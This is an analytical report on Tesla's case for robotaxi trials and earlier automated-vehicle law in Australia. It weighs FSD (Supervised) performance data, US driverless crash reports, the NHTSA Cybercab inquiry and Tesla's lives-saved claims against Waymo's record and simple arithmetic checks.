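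At the end of 2024, the states and territories had yet to start changing their laws and systems to support the Automated Vehicle Safety Law. They were waiting for national policies that the National Transport Commission and the governments were still developing. All eight state and territory governments will eventually have to make these changes, but the 2025 decision allows them to move at different speeds. A company could therefore be able to run robotaxis in one city but not in another.

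Public reporting has been slow too. The Department of Infrastructure published its account of progress to December 2024 on 17 November 2025, almost a year later. This delay makes it difficult to tell whether the work is on schedule.

Tesla's case is strongest on trials. Its 2024 consultation response complained of "significant state and territory-level fragmentation of trial requirements". According to the action plan, officials are looking at a more nationally aligned approach to trials, so governments also see room for improvement. Tesla's other complaint in 2026, about "uncertain timelines", is easy to support because, after targets of 2020 and 2026, there is still no firm date for full operation.

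### What Tesla and Waymo asked for in 2024

Tesla and Waymo both supported a national framework in their responses to the 2024 consultation and wanted a clear timetable. Waymo urged the government to meet its 2026 target and publish a plan for doing so. It argued against waiting for the UN regulation, which it said was several years away and would cover only the approval of the driving system. The UN forum agreed on the regulation two years later, but by then the 2026 target could no longer be met.

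The government had asked whether it should restrict the use of an ADS to approved trials until the law was in place, and the companies disagreed. Tesla objected that this would impose a moratorium on the technology in Australia and lead developers to favour other markets. It said existing laws "may be sufficient to facilitate limited deployments within states or territories". It also wanted a federal code of practice for trials, based on the British one. The trial it requested in 2026 follows from this position, and conditional deployment gives it part of what it wanted.

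Waymo focused more on how decisions would be made under the permanent system. It wanted one expert federal regulator to approve or reject each driving system based on a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system is safe enough for the places and conditions where it will operate. Waymo accepted that states should keep control of passenger transport, but asked them to consider recognising each other's permits. Tesla went further and wanted the federal government to license commercial services, so that a company could run robotaxis or trucks across state borders.

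Both companies opposed treating routine software updates as new installations of an ADS. Tesla would accept a new certification when an update substantially changed where or how the system could operate, such as adding motorways to a system approved for city streets. That threshold seems reasonable, but a small software change can also cause a serious fault, so the regulator would still need to know about updates that fall below it.

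Waymo strongly opposed a proposal that all remote staff work in Australia. It said the rules should distinguish between driving a car remotely and advising a car that is still driving itself. Tesla drew a similar distinction, but suggested that remote operators hold an Australian driver's licence. It also said that contracts between companies should help determine who is responsible for remote operation. That might suit the companies, but an injured cyclist would be better off if one ADSE were clearly responsible.

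Waymo and Tesla also disagreed about when a car should have to carry a person. Waymo opposed always requiring one in cars with manual controls, because its own cars have steering wheels and often travel empty. Tesla said that a licensed driver should be required only where a human could drive the car or had to act as a backup. Read literally, Tesla's proposal would require a licensed driver in a Model Y robotaxi but not in a standard Cybercab. Tesla appears to have assumed that robotaxis would have no manual controls, but some of those it has since run do have them.

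Some of Tesla's other requests would have reduced public oversight. It wanted the register to cover only automated cars that people can buy and drive themselves, which would leave out robotaxis. It also wanted the chance to remove confidential or commercially sensitive details before the regulator shared data. The register as currently described has no exception for robotaxis. There is a good case for including them, because passengers and other road users have no other easy way to find out who is responsible for the car.

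Tesla also asked the regulator to suspend certifications in stages where possible, for example by reducing the number of cars or stopping night-time driving, and to cancel them only in extreme cases. This would avoid shutting down a whole service over a problem that affected only part of it. But the regulator would still need the power to stop the entire fleet immediately for a serious fault that could occur anywhere.

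## How does Tesla's system work, and how has it done on Australian roads?

Tesla's system drives using camera images, without the laser sensors that most robotaxi companies use. Australian drivers have had the supervised version, FSD (Supervised), since September 2025. It handles much ordinary driving well, but a Queensland research team that used it daily for more than three months had to step in on every trip.

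### From camera images to steering

Tesla's current cars have 8 to 11 exterior cameras and another facing the cabin, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A computer in the car feeds the video into a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules engineers wrote. The network works out how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake, and revises these as new images arrive.

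Engineers call this approach "end-to-end" driving. In older systems, separate programs identified objects, predicted where they would move and chose a path, often using handwritten rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the shift from those systems to large driving models, including Tesla's. A network trained this way can learn behaviour that is hard to write as rules, such as edging forward at a busy intersection, but engineers can't easily trace a mistake to one faulty rule.

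The training examples come largely from video sent back by Tesla customers' cars. The network produces a driving response to a recorded situation, and Tesla's computers adjust the network to bring its response closer to what a good driver did. A large fleet helps because it encounters unusual situations more often. For Australia, Tesla's training and testing also covered local signs, school zones and Melbourne's hook turns, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Begins Staged Rollout of FSD (Supervised) in Australia and New Zealand*.

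Tesla then sends the new software to its cars over the internet, so a good record with one version is only partial evidence of how the next will perform.

The driver turns the system on with a scroll wheel or stalk and can take over by braking or steering, according to Tesla's Australian product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

### Cameras alone, or lidar and radar too?

Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, combine cameras with lidar and radar. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, while radar uses radio waves. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates the three sensors as follows:

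| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways resolution | Very high | High | Low |
| Performance in bad weather | Poor | Poor | Very good |
| Durability | Moderate | High | Very high |

The best argument for using only cameras is that they are cheap and roads were designed for drivers who rely on sight. Lidar is little help with most signs, traffic lights and lane markings. There is also some evidence that a camera-only system can drive well. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only research model that rivals the best multi-sensor systems, although the paper still describes lidar as important for robustness.

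Tesla's system passed all ten cases that researchers ran at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Robotic platforms stood in for an aggressive driver and a jaywalking pedestrian. The test was small, however, and the car's normal speed on the test road was only about 32 km/h.

The best argument for lidar is that it provides an independent check on the cameras. A camera system uses a neural network to infer distance from flat images, and the network can be wrong, whereas lidar measures distance directly. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a small rover with a main controller that used cameras and a backup controller that relied on lidar alone. The paper argues that the safety of learned components is hard to guarantee, and that lidar data can be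 processed without them.

Most robotaxi companies also map lanes, signs and traffic lights in detail before they open a service. The maps give the car advance information about each intersection, but making and updating them takes work. A car that doesn't need them can try almost any road, which is attractive in a country as large as Australia.

Tesla's decision to leave out lidar is easier to defend for a supervised product, because the driver can take over. Tesla also runs cars without drivers in Texas, so lidar is evidently not essential for driverless operation. Lidar could still make a driverless car safer, since nobody on board can correct a misjudged distance.

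### How FSD (Supervised) reached Australia

In July 2023, more than two years before the launch, a Tesla employee in Melbourne asked the federal Department of Infrastructure what requirements applied to several categories of automatic steering. Officials replied that the Australian Design Rule on steering, ADR 90, had no requirements for these categories yet, and suggested contacting the state registration authorities, which could set their own.

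The department wrote in its February 2025 email about NOA that drivers could not legally take their hands off the wheel. Two months later, a Queensland transport official warned colleagues in other governments that Tesla planned to launch FSD (Supervised) in roughly four to six weeks. The official described it as "extremely advanced" driver assistance and worried that drivers would become complacent while remaining liable. Queensland drafted standard answers for the public and the media, and shared them with other states in May.

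The official's email also mentions a discussion of trials at the meeting with Tesla but gives no details. It suggests that the company had raised the subject with Queensland about 18 months before its Senate submission.

Before the public release, Tesla tested the software on closed tracks and let a small group of early-access drivers use it around Melbourne and Sydney, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Launches FSD Supervised V14 in Australia and New Zealand* (2026). Tesla released it publicly on 18 September 2025, more than three months later than Queensland had expected. The Driven's *Tesla says latest version of FSD Supervised software starts rolling out* (2026) reported that Australia and New Zealand were the first right-hand-drive markets to get the system.

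The released emails don't show how the states resolved whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. People do use the system hands-free. A CarExpert reviewer wrote in *This Tesla self drove me 50km to Bunnings on its own almost* that "you genuinely don't have to touch any controls".

### Price, supported cars and software

FSD (Supervised) costs $149 a month, or $75 for owners who already have Enhanced Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance package, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions*. Tesla originally sold it for a one-off $10,100, but stopped offering that option to new buyers at the end of March 2026.

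The car needs Hardware 4, Tesla's newer set of cameras and computer. That means a Model 3 built since the September 2023 facelift or a Model Y built from late January 2024, according to The Beep's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 lands in Australia claiming faster reactions*. Particle.news estimated that only about 40,000 of the roughly 140,000 Teslas in Australia qualified at launch. Tesla's subscription page also lists the older computer 3.0 as eligible, but the company's product description limits the main feature to computer 4.0. In August 2026 Tesla was still developing a "Lite" version for the older cars, according to *Tesla FSD V14 Lite for AU/NZ HW3 Owners* (2026), a blog post by the accessories seller Basenor.

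Australian cars ran version 13 of the software until 19 June 2026, when Tesla began sending out version 14.3.3. Tesla says version 14 reacts about 20 per cent faster, according to Autocar's *Tesla rolls out updated Full Self-Driving suite in New Zealand*.

### The Queensland test

The most useful independent evidence comes from Zheng, a professor of civil engineering at the University of Queensland whose chair is sponsored by the state transport department. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes how he and his colleagues used a Model Y with FSD every day on Queensland roads. Over more than 100 days, they recorded over 500 "safety-critical events", in which the driver had to intervene or the car showed an important limitation in how it interpreted the road.

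Several errors kept coming back:

- The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small bridge in Zheng's neighbourhood.
- The driver had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time where speed limits applied only at certain hours, as in school zones. Once, the car slowed for a school zone in the evening.
- At merges where drivers take turns, the car sometimes failed to negotiate. In one case neither it nor the other vehicle slowed down.
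- It struggled with complex roundabouts, and with steep or poorly marked streets full of parked cars.
- It mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians, and became less accurate when bad weather obscured the lane markings.

Near a railway crossing, the car ahead stopped and Zheng braked hard because his own car could have ended up on the tracks.

Zheng found the system "far more capable than many people realise", with a precision that a human would struggle to match, but also less capable than many assume. Most of the problems came up in everyday situations. He wants governments to help by painting clearer lane markings, repeating speed signs and simplifying confusing intersections.

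A state would need to know how far the team drove, how many of the 500 events could have ended in a crash, and how often a human driver would have made a comparable mistake, but the article doesn't include these figures. Most of the driving probably took place before version 14, which may have fixed some of the errors. The team has also started White Box Autonomy, a public archive of such events that accepts reports from other users and records smooth drives as well as problems.

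Lidar may not have prevented many of these mistakes. More precise distance measurements don't show whether it is a school day or whether another driver intends to give way. A detailed map might have helped more, by recording the hours of each school zone and the lanes on the bridge.

Any speeding in a trial counts as a serious incident, so if a robotaxi ignored school-zone speed limits as often as Zheng's car seems to have done, Tesla would be filing reports frequently.

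Other drivers have had a much easier time. Harald Murphy, an electric car enthusiast, drove his Model Y 13,577 kilometres around Australia soon after the launch and estimated that he drove fewer than 10 of them manually, according to the fan site TeslaMagz. The roads partly explain the difference, since a trip around the country is mostly on long highways. The two drivers also used different measures. Murphy estimated the distance he drove manually instead of counting interventions, and braking once to avoid a crash adds almost nothing to that distance.

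There is less evidence on hook turns, in which a driver turning right waits on the left side of the intersection. Central Melbourne uses these turns to keep trams moving. *Tesla's Self-Driving Tech Arrives in Australia, Warts and All* (2026) reported that the system had trouble with hook turns and roundabouts, although its performance on highways and in cities impressed early users.

RACQ's *The road to self-driving cars* quotes a statement from Queensland's transport department that no vehicle available in Australia is "safe enough to operate in 'self-driving' mode without a driver monitoring".

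### Crashes and court cases

By early December 2026, no Australian crash had been publicly confirmed to have happened with FSD (Supervised) on. The closest case was in August in the Melbourne suburb of Bentleigh East, where a Tesla crashed head-on into a car carrying a mother and her six-month-old baby and wrote it off. 3AW's *Mother details 'terrifying' head-on crash with alleged self-driving vehicle* (2026) called the Tesla an "alleged" self-driving car and gave no evidence of what was controlling it.

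An earlier case shows why the car's data matters. A Melbourne driver who left a pedestrian with permanent brain injuries blamed Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver assistance, for two years. Investigators found that Autopilot was off for the 30 seconds before impact, and the driver pleaded guilty, according to CarExpert's *Tesla Autopilot vindicated in Melbourne hit and run*.

Tesla also faces a class action in the Federal Court. Owners of the Model 3 and Model Y accuse it of misleading buyers about self-driving capability, battery range and phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no apparent reason. The case began before FSD (Supervised) reached Australia, so it mainly concerns Tesla's earlier promises. *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025), last revised in August 2026, lists no settlement, and the parties were still exchanging evidence. No penalty or recall over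 FSD (Supervised) in Australia had been reported by early December.

### The 160 million kilometres

Tesla had published the 160 million kilometre figure a month before its Senate submission, along with crash data for Australia and New Zealand for the year to 16 September 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the numbers in *特斯拉FSD澳新上线一周年* (2026).

| | FSD (Supervised) on | Human driving, active safety features on |
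|---|---|---|
| Distance | 160 million km | 2.4 billion km |
| Distance per collision | 1.78 million km | 1.07 million km |
| Distance per automatic emergency braking | 17,432 km | 5,989 km |
| Distance per hard braking | 1,823 km | 180 km |

This works out at about 90 collisions with the system on, and a collision rate 40 per cent lower than for human driving. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is fairer than the comparison on the company's Australian product page, where Tesla advertises seven times fewer collisions. According to the footnote, that figure compares Teslas around the world with an estimated American average. Carrier Management (2026) reported that ten researchers had criticised Tesla's wider safety statistics for comparisons of this kind, partly because the average American car is much older than the average Tesla.

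The Australian comparison has weaknesses too. The reported figures don't separate motorways from city streets, and drivers may use the system more on easy roads. Only newer cars can run it, while the human-driven group probably includes older ones. The cars used version 13 for about nine of the twelve months.

### Why supervised driving is a poor test of driverless driving

A human supervised all 160 million kilometres, which is the bigger problem for Tesla's robotaxi case. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* notes that the safety of FSD (Supervised) depends on both the software and the person's ability to monitor it and step in. The collision rate therefore measures the software and the person together.

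Suppose, for simplicity, that software errors caused all 90 collisions. If drivers caught nine out of ten errors that would otherwise have led to a crash, the software made 900 such errors, or one every 178,000 kilometres. If drivers caught 99 out of 100, it made 9,000, or one every 18,000 kilometres. Tesla would report 90 collisions in both cases, but without a driver the second system would crash ten times as often as the first, and both would crash far more often than Tesla's human drivers do.

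The true number could also be much lower. Other road users must have caused some of the collisions, and drivers sometimes take over when the car would have been fine. A robotaxi service could avoid difficult roads and bad weather, which a customer's car can't always do. So the record can't show whether Tesla's software would be safe without a driver supervising it.

Tesla could narrow the range by publishing how often drivers take over and using simulations to estimate what would have happened if they hadn't. The figures IT之家 reported don't include a takeover rate. A trial with safety drivers would have the same basic limitation, but the state would at least see the emergency takeovers in Tesla's monthly reports.

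## What has Tesla's driverless service in the United States shown?

Tesla has shown that its cars can carry paying passengers in several American cities with no employee on board, but not yet how safely they do it. By the end of September 2026, the cars had driven about 3.2 million kilometres this way, which is too short a distance to show how often they would seriously injure someone.

### How the service grew

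Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Ys. Each had a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). These employees, often called safety monitors, sat on the passenger side. Within days, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, was looking into apparent traffic violations.

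Tesla began removing the monitors from its cars on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). On 3 June, it announced driverless cars across the Austin metropolitan area. *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin* (The News International, 2026) called them the company's first, although a few seem to have been running since January. Driverless cars followed in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July.

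The Cybercab entered service in Austin on 3 September at an invitation-only event, and Tesla began charging for rides the next day. The cars covered the same part of the city as the Model Ys. International Business Times reported that some test Cybercabs still had a safety monitor in the passenger seat.

On 13 November, Tesla began taking Cybercab orders from invited private buyers. International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026) puts the price at US$29,990, plus US$299 a month for a subscription the car needs to work. Owners can use the car only in Tesla's service areas in Texas and Florida, and can't earn money with it. Tesla expected to deliver the first cars in Austin in December. The sales are a commercial milestone but not much of a technical one, because private Cybercabs have to stay in the same areas as the taxis. CarsGuide's *'Bait and switch'*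 said it was unclear whether the car would ever reach Australia.

### Cities, cars and distance

By late November, the service covered Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. It also covered the San Francisco Bay Area, the only one of these areas that still had safety drivers.

Tesla's Bay Area cars use FSD (Supervised), according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), so Robotaxi rides there still need a human driver to supervise. California allows Waymo and Zoox to sell driverless rides, but not Tesla, Motorhead notes. Tesla was preparing to open in Phoenix and Las Vegas in July, but neither was on the November list.

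Tesla's registered robotaxi fleet in Texas grew from about 420 in late August, including 45 Cybercabs, to about 1,307 by late November. International Business Times put the number of Cybercabs in Austin at 573. But registered cars don't necessarily carry passengers. In early September, the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker counted just over 200 Tesla robotaxis running without safety drivers in Texas and Florida, compared with more than 4,000 for Waymo in 14 cities, according to The Texas Tribune.

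Tesla charts its paid distance but doesn't seem to publish the number of rides. Tencent News reported from Tesla's third-quarter results that the driverless distance reached almost 3.2 million kilometres by the end of September, about an eightfold rise on the previous quarter, so the cars covered most of that distance in three months.

Tesla's other reported distances include trips with employees in the cars. VectorShift's summary of Tesla's October 2025 earnings call lists more than 400,000 kilometres in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat, and more than 1.6 million in the Bay Area with a driver. At that time, the Austin cars still had an employee on the passenger side to monitor them.

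Tesla has also used data from supervised driving to argue for driverless cars. In *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (2026), Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering told a US Senate committee in February that the robotaxi software was a Level 4 system. The collision rates in his testimony, however, came from customers using FSD (Supervised).

### The crash reports

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, including many minor ones. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 reports for the company's robotaxis between July 2025 and September 2026.

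| | Employee in the car | No employee in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with injuries | 2 | At least 1 |
| Crashes with hospital treatment | 1 | At least 1 |
| Distance | No matching figure | About 3.2 million km |
| Distance per reported crash | Unknown | About 130,000 km |

The numbers are small, but they suggest that the crash rate of Tesla's driverless cars fell. Reported crashes tripled, from 6 in May and June, the first months with any, to 18 from July to September, while the distance driven grew about eightfold. The newsletter's claim that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than the distance driven therefore looks wrong for the driverless cars.

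A crash recorded as causing an injury can be minor. In Dallas in September, a Model Y with two riders drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 47 km/h, and one rider later said they had sought medical care. NHTSA's data lists this as a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. A human driver could easily have hit the same pothole and would probably not have reported it.

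The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without knowing how far the Cybercabs drove, it isn't possible to say whether they crash more often than the Model Ys. Motorhead's count probably includes some of the eight, so the two totals can't be added.

Tesla's disclosure has been uneven. Its Dallas report describes what happened, which is the most useful information for judging the system. But in two reports of crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, Tesla left the operator out of the driver field and mentioned them only in the description. The Texas Tribune reports that NHTSA is also investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report some crashes promptly.

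Crash reports leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. On 9 October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition based on allegations that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA had no reports of related crashes or injuries, according to its notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. The evidence is limited, but Zheng's team had the same problem with FSD (Supervised) in Queensland, so an Australian state would have good reason to test for it.

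### Remote assistance

A robotaxi that gets stuck may need help from someone elsewhere. SAE's standard distinguishes between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person advises the car, for example by confirming that it can go around a parked truck, and the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after Tesla began removing monitors in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. The report on the fifth crash doesn't explain why the car needed help. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

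These crashes show that the software sometimes can't finish a trip alone, and that getting a car moving again carries its own risks. They don't disqualify Tesla's system from Level 4, which requires a car to be able to reach a safe stop without a human but allows a human to move it afterwards.

Passengers can get help too by pressing the stop button in a Cybercab, which makes the car pull over when it is safe and connects them to Tesla's support staff.

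Remote support does not replace a safety driver in an emergency. A remote worker sees only what the cameras send, with a slight delay, and may not be watching when a child runs onto the road, so the car has to respond on its own.

Remote driving could also complicate an Australian trial. Victoria treats the permit holder as the driver only while the car is in automated mode. A car someone steers from an office is arguably not in that mode, so the state would need to decide who is responsible for it.

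### How Tesla compares with Waymo

Waymo has much stronger evidence. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a human driver, more than 130 times Tesla's driverless distance. The table converts Waymo's published crash rates to kilometres.

| Crashes per million km | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.42 | 2.34 | 82% fewer |
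| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.18 | 1.00 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | Less than 0.01 | 0.13 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic volumes in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

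The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. A robotaxi can avoid running a red light, but it can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

Waymo charts 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how far chance could have affected its results. Applying the same statistical method to its crash counts gives approximate intervals. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes (interval roughly 157 to 212), compared with just over 1,000 expected from human drivers. They imply about 3 serious crashes (interval roughly 0.6 to 9), compared with 58 expected. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain either difference.

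The benchmark could still be flawed. It includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so it sets a lower standard than a sober, attentive person in a new car would. Waymo also couldn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets others download the data. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had raised two other limits: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare.

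Tesla's driverless cars had at least one injury crash in 3.2 million kilometres. If that was the only one, the rate is about 0.3 per million kilometres, slightly lower than Waymo's. But with a single crash, the 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to about 1.7. Even the top of that range is below the human benchmark for Austin of about 2.0, which is mildly encouraging for Tesla. A second injury crash would push the top of the range above 2.0.

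Tesla's driverless cars have had no serious crashes in 3.2 million kilometres, but that distance is far too short to judge their rate of serious crashes. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, it would produce about 0.4 serious crashes, so average human drivers would most likely have had none either. Tesla would need roughly 23 million kilometres without a serious crash to show with reasonable confidence that its cars have a lower rate than human drivers. It could reach that distance fairly soon, since its driverless distance was still growing by at least 10 per cent a week in October, according to Tencent News.

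Other differences make a comparison harder. Waymo's benchmark is specific to the places where Waymo drives, while Tesla's distance is spread across several cities, including some outside Waymo's analysis. Tesla hasn't published a similar study of its own driverless cars. The fairest comparison would be in Austin, where Waymo has driven about 34 million kilometres and had about 0.3 injury crashes per million, but Tesla would have to publish its driverless distance in the city.

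Tesla's 24 reported crashes are not comparable with police figures for human drivers, because NHTSA's reports include bumps that a human driver would never report to the police. Of Waymo's reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions, 41 per cent changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour.

### The inquiry into the Cybercab

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Cybercab on 3 September, the day the car entered service. The agency is examining how Tesla certified that a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors meets the federal safety standards. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It concerns the vehicle's design, not how well the software drives.

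In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet vehicle standards. The regulator, NHTSA, can check afterwards but doesn't approve designs in advance. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reported that NHTSA had begun work on eight changes to its rules, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but that the existing standards would apply until it finished.

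One of those standards requires a foot control to activate the service brakes, and the Cybercab has none. Tesla will probably argue that such rules don't apply to a car without a human driver, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. That argument makes some sense, because a brake pedal is useless with nobody there to press it, but it isn't obvious that a manufacturer should be able to decide for itself whether the rules apply. Zoox was more cautious and petitioned NHTSA, which approved its request in July, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*.

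On 10 September, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to US$139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully. The agency asked, among other things, whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car. If it had, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. According to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version of Tesla's response contains a single sentence, which declares the whole file confidential business information. The inquiry was still open in late November, and NHTSA had not announced a finding by early December.

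Tesla couldn't launch a Cybercab this way in Australia, because the Department of Infrastructure would first have to agree that a rule about foot brakes doesn't apply. Approval in advance is slower, but it would settle the question before anyone rode in the car. The department could also ask Tesla for its answers to NHTSA, which the public can't read.

### What Tesla predicted

Tesla has mostly done what it said it would do with robotaxis since 2025, but often later and on a smaller scale.

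| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reach half of the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla cut the goal to 8 to 10 metropolitan areas in October 2025 |
| Operate in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas by the end of 2025 | Seven by July 2026 and about eight by late November, including the Bay Area with safety drivers |
| Remove safety drivers from large parts of Austin by the end of 2025 | The first cars went driverless in January 2026, and Tesla announced service across the metropolitan area in June |
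| Start making the Cybercab in the second quarter of 2026 | Production began that quarter |
| Sell the Cybercab for less than US$30,000 | Orders opened to invited buyers in November 2026, with a compulsory subscription on top |

Longport, an investment site, reported the goal of covering half the population and described the October 2025 forecast as a significant narrowing. Both the old and new goals depended partly on regulators. But regulation doesn't explain all of the delay, because Texas let Tesla operate and Tesla still took until June to remove the monitors across Austin.

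The biggest change was in how Tesla expected to expand. Before the Austin launch, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called its technology "a general solution that works anywhere", in contrast to Waymo's city-by-city approach. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reported that by July 2026, he and other executives were explaining the details of opening in individual cities. Moravy attributed this partly to different regulations. Tesla's update that month listed testing, permits and training for emergency services as part of preparing for new cities.

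In October 2026, Tesla promised that customers' own cars would be able to drive unsupervised in 2027, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Musk eventually wants owners to hire out their cars as taxis when they aren't using them. Tesla doesn't currently allow this, even for private buyers of a Cybercab.

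## Do the safety and economic claims hold up?

Tesla claims that introducing a national law earlier would save hundreds of lives. That figure looks far too high for the two years in question, because Australia could hardly put enough automated vehicles on the road in that time. It is more plausible as an estimate over several decades. A small trial couldn't show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, but it could show a lot about how they handle Australian roads.

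### Where the numbers come from

Tesla told the Senate committee that bringing the Automated Vehicle Safety Law (AVSL) forward from 2029 to 2027 would save hundreds of lives, prevent thousands of injuries and "unlock more than $10 billion in safety, productivity, environmental, and economic benefits". According to the passage Information Age quoted, the Autonomous Vehicle Association of Australia "independently modelled" these benefits, and the government already has the results.

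By early December 2026, neither a public copy of the model nor a website for the association had been found. The model's authors, funders and assumptions are therefore unknown, and outsiders cannot check how independent it is. Tesla says the government has a copy, and the government could help by publishing it.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the assumed number of automated vehicles on the road. Goldin (2024), in *New Studies*, reported a calculation by the US industry group Chamber of Progress that automated vehicles could have saved up to 1,300 lives in California from 2020 to 2022 if the state had allowed their full deployment throughout those years.

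Australian forecasts have also been premature. Government News reported that an economist working with the Australian Driverless Vehicle Initiative, an earlier industry body, had estimated $95 billion a year. His report warned of rapid, uncontrolled adoption from 2020, but Australians still can't buy an automated vehicle in 2026.

### How many lives could two years save?

A simple formula gives a rough check on Tesla's claim:

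lives saved = road deaths per year × years × share of travel that is automated × reduction in the death rate

About 1,300 is a reasonable round figure for annual road deaths in Australia. The federal government commissioned a study from the Centre for International Economics, *The Economic Impacts of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), whose count of fatal crashes implies between about 1,100 and 1,400 deaths a year from 2016 to 2020.

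The figure of 80 per cent for the reduction in the death rate is generous but not absurd. It is close to the fall in injury crashes that Waymo reports for its own cars. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans* (Walford, 2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile in four cities. Tesla has yet to show a reduction of this size for its driverless cars.

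"Hundreds" of lives must mean at least 200. With 1,300 deaths a year and an 80 per cent reduction, saving 200 lives over two years requires automated vehicles to do about 9.6 per cent of all driving. That share depends more on the assumed safety of the cars than on the exact death toll, since it only changes from 10.4 per cent at 1,200 deaths a year to 8.9 per cent at 1,400.

| Reduction in deaths | Basis for the figure | Share of travel needed to save 200 lives in two years |
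|---|---|---|
| 93% | Automated vehicles prevent every crash linked to human error | 8% |
| 80% | Roughly Waymo's reduction in injury crashes | 10% |
| 71% | The central assumption in the government-commissioned study | 11% |
| 48% | The low assumption in the same study | 16% |

Assuming roughly one death for every 200 million kilometres driven, 1,300 deaths imply about 260 billion kilometres of driving a year. A robotaxi that drives 200 kilometres a day covers 73,000 kilometres a year, so providing 10 per cent of Australian travel would take roughly 340,000 robotaxis, about 80 times Waymo's American fleet in September 2026. Because Australia would start with almost no robotaxis, their share would have to rise well above 10 per cent by the end of the two years to average that much.

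Including private cars doesn't make up the difference. Teslas in Australia and New Zealand drove about 2.6 billion kilometres in the year to September 2026, equal to 1 per cent of the distance driven in Australia. If all those cars had driven themselves for two years with an 80 per cent lower death rate, they would have saved about 20 lives.

Even a fleet of 5,000 robotaxis, which would be very ambitious for 2027 and 2028, would do only about 0.14 per cent of Australian driving and save roughly three lives over the two years. That estimate may be too high, because robotaxis start in cities, where driving causes fewer deaths per kilometre than on country roads. A robotaxi trip also doesn't replace any human driving if the passenger would otherwise have taken the train.

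Tesla's claimed reduction in injuries would be easier to achieve. The Centre for International Economics counts about 38,600 people admitted to hospital after crashes in 2018 and estimates that another 231,000 had lesser injuries. If the claim covers every minor injury, robotaxis would need to account for about 0.5 per cent of travel to prevent 2,000 injuries in two years, which would take about 17,000 vehicles. The fleet of 5,000 would prevent about 600 injuries in that time, most of them minor.

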